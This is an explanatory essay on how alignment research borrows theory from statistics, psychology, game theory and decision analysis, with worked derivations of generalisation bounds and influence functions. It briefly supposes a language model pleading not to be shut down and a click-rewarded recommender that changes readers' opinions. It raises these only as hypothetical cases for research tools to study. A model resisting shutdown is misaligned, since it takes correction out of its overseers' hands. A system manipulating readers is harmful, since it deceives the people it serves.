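# When borrowing established academic theory pays off for alignment research

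## What alignment research has borrowed and from where

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. The paper treats alignment as one part of AI safety and leaves aside whose wishes should count. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in 1960, when he warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they have put into it.

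Most alignment research is recent, but much of its mathematics is older. Researchers have taken tools from psychology, robust statistics, game theory, Bayesian statistics, causal inference and decision analysis and applied them to neural networks, which most of the tools' inventors did not have in mind. Each tool came with assumptions that suited its first use, so researchers who borrow it have to check which of them still hold.

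### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, which they described as far smaller than the best models of the time.

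The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For text, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters and $\mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z_i$. Training tries to make the average over all $N$ examples small:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta).$$

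It does this by small steps. The gradient, $\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta)$, is the list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss rises if that parameter goes up a little. A training program estimates the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly in the downhill direction, and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. It helps to picture a landscape in which position stands for the parameters and height for the loss, so that training is a walk downhill. At no point does anyone write down the method by which the finished network gets its answers.

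Many different parameter settings can reach about the same loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that networks that do equally well on the training data can compute their outputs in quite different ways and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues explain that further training is expensive and risks overfitting, in which the network learns accidental patterns in its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

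Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset that shows the behaviour the developer wants, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns from these comparisons to score outputs, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that all these methods act on the model indirectly, by changing the training data, which shape what forms inside the model.

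### What an import can carry

Here, an import is a definition, model, method or theorem that researchers take from an established discipline and apply to a problem in alignment research. It can provide one or more of a vocabulary, a model, an estimator and a guarantee.

Chess ratings have a vocabulary, a model, an estimator and a guarantee. The vocabulary is the notion of a player's "strength", a single quantity that underlies their wins and losses. The model is a rule that turns two players' strengths into the probability that one beats the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits Ernst Zermelo with first writing down the best-known such rule, in 1928, for chess. An estimator is a procedure that computes an approximate value of a quantity from data or from a trained network. For chess, it takes a table of results and returns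 a strength for each player, but if any group of players has never lost to the rest, some of the strengths grow without limit. A guarantee is what must be true when a theorem's assumptions hold. If the results follow the rule and enough games link all the players, the computed strengths approach the true ones, up to the choice of scale.

Researchers can borrow these four separately. One might adopt only the word "strength". Another might run the estimator on results that don't follow the rule. It will still return a number for every player, but the theorem no longer applies to those numbers, so experiments have to show what they are useful for.

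### The six imports

**Choice models.** In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings, or opinions on disputed public issues. His method relies on the fact that people who compare the same two specimens on different occasions do not always give the same answer. The larger the share of judgments that favour one specimen, the further apart the two are on his scale. Thurstone stated the law for one observer who judges each pair many times. Extending it to a group of judges required a further assumption, which he thought safe as long as prejudices did not split the group "in some curious way".

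The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived independently at Zermelo's model in 1952. The model gives each item a positive number for its worth, and the chance of choosing an item from a pair is its share of the pair's total. Bradley (1982) recalls in *Paired Comparisons* that he was working on taste tests, where judges tire quickly and do best with few samples at a time. In an early example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge and seven with the second. In a 1959 book, R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule for any number of options from an axiom about choice. The probability of a choice is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options (Decision Science News).

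One alignment problem is that people often recognise the behaviour they want but cannot specify it, or even demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced this problem with simulated robots, whose tasks included a backflip. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers. They cited as precedents the Bradley–Terry model, the choice rule of Luce and Roger Shepard, and the Elo ratings used in chess. Hamilton and colleagues now list the development of large language models among the uses of the Bradley–Terry model, along with wine tasting and font selection.

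**Influence functions** began with a problem in data analysis: a few odd cases can pull a fitted line towards them. Cook and Weisberg note in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that the fit may then reflect the peculiarities of those cases more than the overall relationship. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of what each data point contributes to the estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) had taken a theoretical approach. It studied the derivative of an estimator, roughly how fast the estimate changes when a given value gets a little more weight, to tell which estimators withstand bad data. The two lines of work never fully merged. Cook (1986) thought Hampel's curve might be more of a hindrance than a help in diagnosing individual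 cases.

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models. Alignment researchers can use them to study where a behaviour comes from. For example, a model's plea not to be shut down might be spliced together from passages in its training text, or it might draw on something more sophisticated. A list of the training texts that contributed most to the reply would help show which.

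**Shapley values.** In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked what a player's place in a cooperative game is worth when different groups of players can earn different amounts by working together. He calculated how much each player adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. He proved that no other way of dividing the earnings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In machine learning, the players are training examples or features of an input, and the earnings are a model's accuracy or its output in a particular case, so Shapley values can be used to divide credit or blame for the result among the examples or features.

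**Singular learning theory.** Much of classical statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters describes a different probability distribution. Neural networks often violate this assumption. For example, if a network multiplies a unit's output by zero, the weights that feed that unit can take any value without changing the result. Sumio Watanabe has worked for more than two decades on such models, which statisticians call singular. He studies them in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every region of parameter space and revises it as data arrive, whereas ordinary training follows a single downhill path. He used algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, because the best parameters of a singular model can form shapes with creases and crossings where the usual calculations fail. One of the theory's central quantities is the learning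 coefficient, which measures a solution's effective complexity.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to use singular learning theory to explain how structure forms during training. Under the theory's assumptions, Bayesian learning can favor a simpler, less accurate solution over a more complex, more accurate one when data is limited. They worry about cases where the simpler solution is the misaligned one.

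Alignment researchers borrowed causal mediation analysis from psychology and epidemiology, which have long studied how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and then Judea Pearl in 2001, defined these separate effects in terms of interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it takes. In the drug example, researchers might ask what would happen to patients who took the drug if their blood pressure stayed where it would have been without it. In a neural network, the input corresponds to the drug, the output to the heart attack, and a component inside the network, such as a single unit, to blood pressure. Researchers use this method to find which parts of a network are involved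 in producing a behaviour.

**Influence diagrams.** Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in the early 1980s as a way for decision analysts and their clients to lay out a hard choice. (They are unrelated to influence functions.) The diagram has nodes for uncertain events, decisions and the payoff, and its arrows show what affects what and what the decision maker knows when choosing. Alignment researchers put an AI agent in the place of the decision maker and use the diagram to work out what the agent has an incentive to do. For example, they can ask whether a system that recommends articles and is rewarded for clicks would get more reward by changing its readers' opinions.

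### Three assumptions in plain words

The guarantees that come with these tools depend on conditions, and three of them come up repeatedly.

A loss is *convex* if it is bowl-shaped or, more exactly, if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A strongly convex loss also curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum, and sufficiently small downhill steps lead there from any starting point. The loss for fitting a straight line to a scatter of points by least squares is strongly convex, provided the points do not all sit at the same horizontal position. Cook devised his measure for linear regressions of this kind.

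An *asymptotic result* is one proved in the limit as the amount of data grows without bound. By itself, it doesn't establish how much data is enough. For example, a bell curve describes the share of heads in a series of coin tosses exactly only in the limit, but it is already an excellent approximation at a million tosses. Bradley tested the large-sample approximation for paired comparisons against exact significance levels that he and Terry had worked out for small experiments. The approximation looked usable even with modest numbers of comparisons.

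A *well-specified model* is a statistical model that contains the process that produced the data. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin repeatedly, and the model is that every toss has the same unknown chance of heads, regardless of earlier tosses. The model is well specified because it contains the true value of that chance. With human judgments, nobody knows in advance whether the model is well specified, and Bradley held that statisticians must check where they can. He compared the observed choices with the fitted model's predictions for a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The discrepancy was small, and a correct model would produce one at least that large more than a third of the time. This cannot prove the model right, but Bradley reported that the model usually fitted well in his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer tests. When it did not,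 he often found that one or more of the samples had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever it was in the pair.

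## Setting the test of success before borrowing

Bradley could check his model against taste tests because he knew what a bad fit would look like. Anyone who brings a theory into alignment research needs a comparable test and should write it down before starting, because almost any borrowed theory will produce something its supporters can later cite as success, even if it is only a new term and some encouraging plots.

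### How models move between disciplines

Philosophers of science call the reuse of one discipline's model in another "model transfer". A favourite example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra derived independently. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when the First World War reduced fishing. In the equations, prey multiply if left alone, predators die off without prey, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Economists now use the same equations for employment and the share of national income that goes to wages.

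In *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, Humphreys (2019) calls a reusable piece of mathematics like this a template. Many templates have construction assumptions, the statements from which someone can derive the equations. Humphreys holds that the truth of these assumptions in the new field justifies transferring a template, even if a resemblance between the two fields first suggested it. Researchers can often check directly whether the assumptions are true there.

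Humphreys's example is a model of growing networks. Each new node links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. The number of links per node then follows a power law, in which a few nodes have an enormous number of links. Derek de Solla Price applied an early version to citations between journal articles. Sidney Redner later tested the model's assumption of proportionality on more than a million citations in *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to a hundred citations. Researchers have also applied the model to the World Wide Web, but Humphreys finds no conclusive evidence that the Web grew this way. Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one doesn't show that the model is correct.

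In earlier work, Humphreys thought that what he called computational templates spread widely because scientists keep reusing a small stock of equations they can solve. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, think this leaves out the general idea that comes with the mathematics, such as the idea of separate oscillators falling into step. Their "model template" includes both the mathematics and the idea, because the idea helps researchers see what kind of problem the equations might suit. On either account, a template can spread for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true of the new case. Knuuttila and Loettgers advise taking the supposed universality of power-law networks "with a grain of salt", since scientists usually see only part of a network and power laws are hard to identify in real data.

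### Four levels of payoff

An import can pay off at the level of vocabulary, method, prediction or guarantee.

Borrowed vocabulary succeeds when researchers use it to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. Good evidence would be an experiment that someone thought to run because of a new term. People often go by citation counts instead, but Redner's test suggests that well-cited papers attract citations because they are already well cited. If so, the count partly measures earlier popularity.

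A borrowed method has succeeded if people use it on their own problems and keep using it once they have tried the alternatives. The strongest evidence is use by people with no stake in the theory, especially if the results change what they do. A demonstration in the paper that introduces the method is much weaker evidence, because its authors chose the problem.

A borrowed theory passes the test of **prediction** when it implies something that nobody yet knows, someone writes the prediction down, and an experiment that could have contradicted it then confirms it. The usual substitute is a plausible account, either a curve of roughly the right shape or an explanation that fits existing results. The power laws of the Web are an example of this substitute.

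**Guarantee.** This test is met when the theorem's assumptions hold in the new setting and its guarantee there is strong enough to be useful. Showing this requires checking each assumption and then calculating the guarantee as a number. Citing the theorem next to an estimator that runs without errors isn't enough. Models also tend to change when they move between fields. Herfeld's *Model Transfer in Science* describes how biologists took game theory from economics and gradually replaced its players, strategies and payoffs with their own constructions. After changes that large, someone has to check whether the old theorems still apply.

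The levels don't have to come in this order, since a method can be useful for years without a valid guarantee, and not every valid guarantee is useful.

Theory can also be useful mainly by helping people decide what to attempt, which the scale might seem to undervalue. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay about the mathematical study of agents, gives two examples. Chaos theory provides a strong reason not to try to forecast the weather a month ahead, and programmers avoid slow types of algorithm without calculating an exact running time. These benefits fit best under guarantees, since a proof that something is impractical also rests on assumptions. In the weather example, as the essay notes, the theorems had to be combined with observations of what kind of system the weather is.

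### Three checks on a claimed payoff

The easiest check is to compare the borrowed method with a baseline, the simplest procedure that does the same job without the theory. For tracing a model's reply to its training texts, the baseline could be a keyword search. For estimating a classifier's error rate on new data, it is to count the mistakes on examples set aside before training. A borrowed method that does worse than its baseline may still rest on correct mathematics, but it has not yet proved useful. It helps to name the baseline in advance. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a forum essay broadly sympathetic to theory, warns of "elegance traps", in which researchers with a promising early result keep extending their programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas, and persuade themselves that the later applications are useful.

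A harder check is whether practitioners would have found the method anyway. The essay's question about which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without the theory of relativity has no easy answer. Richard Goodwin's 1967 model of the business cycle shows how hard this can be to judge. It has the same form as the Lotka–Volterra equations, and Goodwin wrote that he had long found Volterra's problem helpful for thinking about capitalism. But he derived his equations from assumptions within economics, so Humphreys does not count them as a transferred template. On Humphreys's account, knowledge of how to solve such equations did carry over.

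Independent rediscovery is probably the best evidence of whether researchers would have found an idea without borrowing it. Bradley and Terry reached Zermelo's model on their own, which suggests that people who need to turn comparisons into scores tend to arrive at something like it. If so, an alignment researcher who borrows the model saves time and gains decades of results about it, but might well have found the formula anyway.

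Herfeld observes that philosophers have mostly studied successful transfers, and that the literature has no systematic account of why transfers fail. The record in alignment research is probably skewed toward successes too, since someone who spends six months on a theory that leads nowhere has little to publish. Six well-known imports are therefore very weak evidence about the odds for a seventh unless we also know how many people tried. Funders are well placed to supply that number, because they have lists of the projects they paid for, including those that produced nothing.

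### Generalisation bounds, a disappointing case

Statistical learning theory tries to bound a model's error on new data using only its error on the training data. Suppose someone fixes a network before seeing any data and then tests it on $n$ independent examples. The probability that its error rate on them is more than $\varepsilon$ below its true error rate is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training is different, because it picks the network after seeing the data, and among a great many candidates some will look good by luck. If it takes $k$ bits to write down a network, there are at most $2^k$ candidates. The probability that even one of them misleads by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $2^k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

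$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Consider a network with one million 32-bit parameters, so that $k$ is 32 million, and 60,000 training examples. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only about 3 and can be ignored. That leaves

$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}000{,}000 \times 0.693}{120{,}000}} \approx 13.6.$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous. With the same data, the added term would fall to 0.1 only if the network fit into about 1,700 bits, or 54 parameters. Reaching 0.1 with all million parameters would take about 1.1 billion examples.

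An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, makes it hard to believe that the calculation is too pessimistic because training only ever reaches a small and simple subset of those networks. They trained image classifiers on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures both times. Its accuracy on test pictures was about 86% after training on the true labels and about 10%, the level of guessing, after training on the random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple class of models would have had trouble fitting the random labels, which would have shown up as a high training error.

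Both runs used the same network and training settings, so a complexity measure that depends only on these cannot explain why only one generalised. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this rules out several standard explanations, including VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measure how flexible a class of models is. They also could not attribute the difference to regularisation, the techniques used to discourage overfitting, because two common ones together added only about three percentage points to test accuracy.

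Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, replied with a bound that depends on the solution training finds. Before looking at the data, they chose a probability distribution over parameter settings around the network's random starting point. After training, they looked for a second distribution, around the trained network, whose settings performed nearly as well. A PAC-Bayes theorem then replaces $k \ln 2$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is roughly the information needed to get from the first to the second. If many settings near the trained network work about equally well, the second distribution can be broad and the divergence small. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, whereas counting 32 bits per parameter would have given more than 10 million.

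They trained their networks on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%. With random labels the bound was 135%, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that had learned nothing it could use on new images. This bound therefore separates the two cases that the older measures couldn't. However, it applies to a network that draws new parameters from the cloud each time it is used, not to the single network that training produced.

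How good Dziugaite and Roy's bound is depends on its purpose. For measuring the error rate, it is much worse than the baseline of testing on held-out images, which gave a bound of around 3%. But Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why networks generalise at all, which means explaining why the held-out error is so low. They claimed only a partial explanation, because their bound is several times larger than the error it is meant to explain.

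Non-vacuous bounds are harder to get for language models because they have far more parameters, neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the usual loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used whole documents as their independent examples. They capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into each prediction, and they trained the models in a form that takes very few bits to write down. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds. They argued that this refutes the idea that larger models are simply better at reciting their training data.

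The compression left the model unable to write coherent text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) prints a sample from the small GPT-2 model that had achieved the best of these document-level bounds, which begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power and- by". The later paper works with tokens instead of documents, so it needs only milder compression and obtains bounds for models that do write coherent text.

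Theorists are still working on generalization bounds. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that tightens as models grow, partly because the loss varies less from token to token in larger models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) works on bounds that leave the trained network unmodified, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) works on bounds for that training method. But a non-vacuous bound only has to be better than random guessing, and it can still be far from the measured loss. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the bound on GPT-2's loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. Random guessing means choosing evenly among about 50,000 tokens. The bound guarantees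 only that the model does as well as choosing among about 29,000, while its measured performance is like choosing among about 165. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound was vacuous.

Even a tight bound would leave out much of what alignment researchers want to know. Dziugaite and Roy, like Lotfi and colleagues, assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Their bounds therefore cannot distinguish networks that differ only on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones that worry Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. Held-out testing has the same limitation, but it takes much less effort and has so far given better numbers.

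## Checking a convexity assumption: influence functions

The theorems behind generalisation bounds hold for neural networks, but the numbers they give are weak. Influence functions, by contrast, give plausible rankings of training examples, but their formula is derived from two assumptions that neural networks violate. The direct way to check whether this matters is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example and seeing what changes. Doing this for every example would take far too much compute, which is why a formula is attractive.

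### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta^\star$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{J}$ over $N$ training examples, and let $z$ be the example to remove. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, start by turning down the weight of $z$ by an amount $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{Q}(\theta, \epsilon) = \mathcal{J}(\theta) - \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta).$$

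At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original objective, and at $\epsilon = 1/N$ the example has dropped out. We write $r(\epsilon)$ for the parameters that minimise $\mathcal{Q}$ at a given $\epsilon$. Strong convexity ensures that $\mathcal{Q}$ has exactly one minimum for each $\epsilon$, so $r$ is a well-defined curve.

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\nabla \mathcal{J}(r(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, r(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

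The second assumption is that training really reached the minimum. Otherwise this equation is already false at $\epsilon = 0$ for the parameters that training produced. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero gives

$$\mathbf{H}\, r'(0) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r'(0) = \mathbf{H}^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star).$$

$\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around $\theta^\star$. The implicit function theorem justifies this step, since the curve $r$ has a derivative at zero if $\mathbf{H}$ is invertible. Strong convexity guarantees that $\mathbf{H}$ is invertible.

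The last step is a first-order expansion. It follows the tangent of the curve from $\epsilon = 0$ out to $\epsilon = 1/N$:

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^\star + \frac{1}{N} \mathbf{H}^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star).$$

For the effect on some measurement $f(\theta)$, such as the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a particular reply, the chain rule gives

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^\star) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top \mathbf{H}^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star).$$

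The influence is large when the gradients for the training example and the measurement line up. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to directions where the loss is nearly flat, because a small push moves the parameters a long way in those directions.

A one-parameter model fitted to the data 0, 0, 0 and 4, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on each point, shows how accurate this is. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 1. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 4 is $1 - 4 = -3$. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 4 moves the mean to $1 - \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.25$, but the true mean of the remaining points is 0.

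Both assumptions hold in this example, so the whole error comes from the last step, which replaces the exact curve $r(\epsilon) = (1 - 4\epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$ with the straight line $1 - 3\epsilon$. For a mean of $N$ points, the formula always gives $(N-1)/N$ of the true shift, so it underestimates the shift by 25% with four points and by 0.1% with a thousand.

### Two repairs for neural networks

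The influence function formula is undefined for a typical neural network. Neural networks are often singular, so some of their weights can change without affecting the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions because training usually stops early. A network also has many minima, so the parameters that retraining would find depend on where retraining starts.

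Koh and Liang's fix was damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. In the example, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises the curvature from 1 to 2, and the estimate becomes $1 - 0.75/2 = 0.625$, which is further from the true answer of 0.

But 0.625 is close to the answer you get by removing the 4 and adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - \theta^\star)^2$ for moving away from the trained value. Damping has the same effect as this penalty. The exact minimum with the penalty is at $4/7$, or about 0.571.

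The other common repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, $\mathbf{G}$. A network's loss curves both because the loss function curves as the outputs change and because the outputs depend non-linearly on the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first kind of curvature and drops the second, as if the network were linear around its current parameters. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), $\mathbf{G}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\mathbf{G} + \lambda \mathbf{I}$ has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$.

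With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, the repaired estimator is

$$\frac{1}{N} \nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (\mathbf{G} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^s).$$

Influence functions can be calculated for any network, but when the loss isn't convex, the original derivation gives no reason to think that the result approximates the effect of retraining.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

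Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran that comparison in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, using datasets that ranged from Iris, a table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the choice of test example and on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

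*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the earlier experiments, starting with cases where the convexity assumption holds. It attributes part of the fragility to the design of the tests, according to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025).

Bae and colleagues asked where the mismatch comes from. They split it into five parts:

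- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. With a strongly convex loss both end in the same place.
- The proximity gap comes from the penalty that damping adds.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training stopped early. Suppose that training on 0, 0, 0 and 4 stopped at $\theta = 2$. Retraining to convergence without the 4 ends at 0, but simply training for longer on all four points would have ended at 1. Half of the move has nothing to do with the missing example.
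- Linearisation error comes from following the tangent instead of the curve.
- Solver error comes from calculating the product with the inverse matrix only approximately.

They trained each model, then retrained it 20 times, deleting a different random example each time. For logistic regression with a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex, all five parts were small, as the theory predicts. For neural networks, the first three dominated, and linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller in most cases. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

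Better numerical methods would not remove the three large parts of the gap with retraining, because each is a difference between two exact quantities. Such methods would have closed the gap if solver error had dominated.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the repaired estimator does approximate and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(\theta, \theta^s\big) - \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

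The first term keeps the network's predictions close to those of the trained network. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from the trained network's output. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing this term amounts to training on the trained network's own predictions instead of the original labels. The middle term pushes the network to do worse on $z$, and the last keeps the parameters near their trained values.

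The definition makes the awkward assumptions true. At $\epsilon = 0$, the first and last terms are both zero at $\theta^s$, and their sum is positive everywhere else. The trained parameters are therefore the only minimum of this new objective, no matter how early training stopped. Its curvature there is exactly $\mathbf{G} + \lambda\mathbf{I}$, so the derivation works again and gives the repaired formula. In the example where training stopped at 2, with damping of 1, the formula gives 1.75 and the PBRF is about 1.71, while retraining gives 0.

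Bae and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The table gives the Pearson correlations of their estimated change in test loss with the change from retraining and with the change from the PBRF.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
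| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network's correlation with retraining is noisy because there were so few deletions, but the correlations provide no evidence that the estimates predict the effects of retraining. The estimates agree much better with the PBRF, though not equally well for every network. For LeNet, the rank correlation was only 0.52, which matters because people mostly use influence functions to rank examples.

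Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions only seemed fragile because earlier work compared them with the wrong quantity. They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is a poor standard for a network that stopped training early, because it mixes the effect of the example with the effect of more training. In that one respect, the substitute is closer to what people wanted to know.

### Scaling up with EK-FAC

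The repaired formula still requires the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that matrix has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoided constructing it by using an iterative method, LiSSA, but LiSSA can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every new query.

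Grosse and colleagues used a tractable approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds on an older method, K-FAC. K-FAC makes two simplifications. First, it ignores curvature between different layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Each entry of this matrix is an average of products, where one factor comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the slopes of the log-probability at its outputs. Second, K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages, which would be exact if the two factors were independent.

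A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC instead stores only two matrices with a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and inverts them separately.

EK-FAC corrects part of this error. It keeps the principal directions that K-FAC finds, along with any errors in them, but re-estimates how much the gradients vary along each one. Researchers can fit EK-FAC once for a model and reuse it for every query.

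Grosse and colleagues tested the method by comparing its estimates with the PBRF rather than with the results of retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which they did not consider the right target. They calculated the PBRF accurately for small networks and approximated it with many steps of further training for a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than a plain dot product of the gradients, which ignores curvature.

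This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF at that size, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is the right thing to approximate, which Grosse and colleagues left open. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained parameters, they expected it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of what the network has learned.

Their findings about language models therefore depend on both steps. For the eight queries whose influence scores they plotted, no training sequence scored above 1, the level at which adding one more copy would make the whole reply about 2.7 times as likely. They concluded that the replies drew on a great many texts. They also found that a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero.

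### Returning to retraining in 2025

Researchers could not tell from agreement with the PBRF whether a better approximation of the curvature makes influence functions more useful, so they later returned to retraining, with a less noisy test. They train many models on random halves of the data and average the results for each half over several runs. They then add up the influence scores of the examples in each half and check whether the totals rank the halves correctly.

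Hong and colleagues did this with small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave better predictions. The full Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or better. Next came the Gauss–Newton matrix without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. In most settings, the largest share of the curvature error came from the step that EK-FAC corrects.

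A small error in the matrix sometimes did the most harm. After ten passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for only 3.5% of the total approximation error but about 72% of the loss in predictive accuracy. After a thousand passes, its share of the accuracy loss was 5%. So this substitution does the most harm when training stops early, at least in networks this small. The differences between the methods also shrank near convergence.

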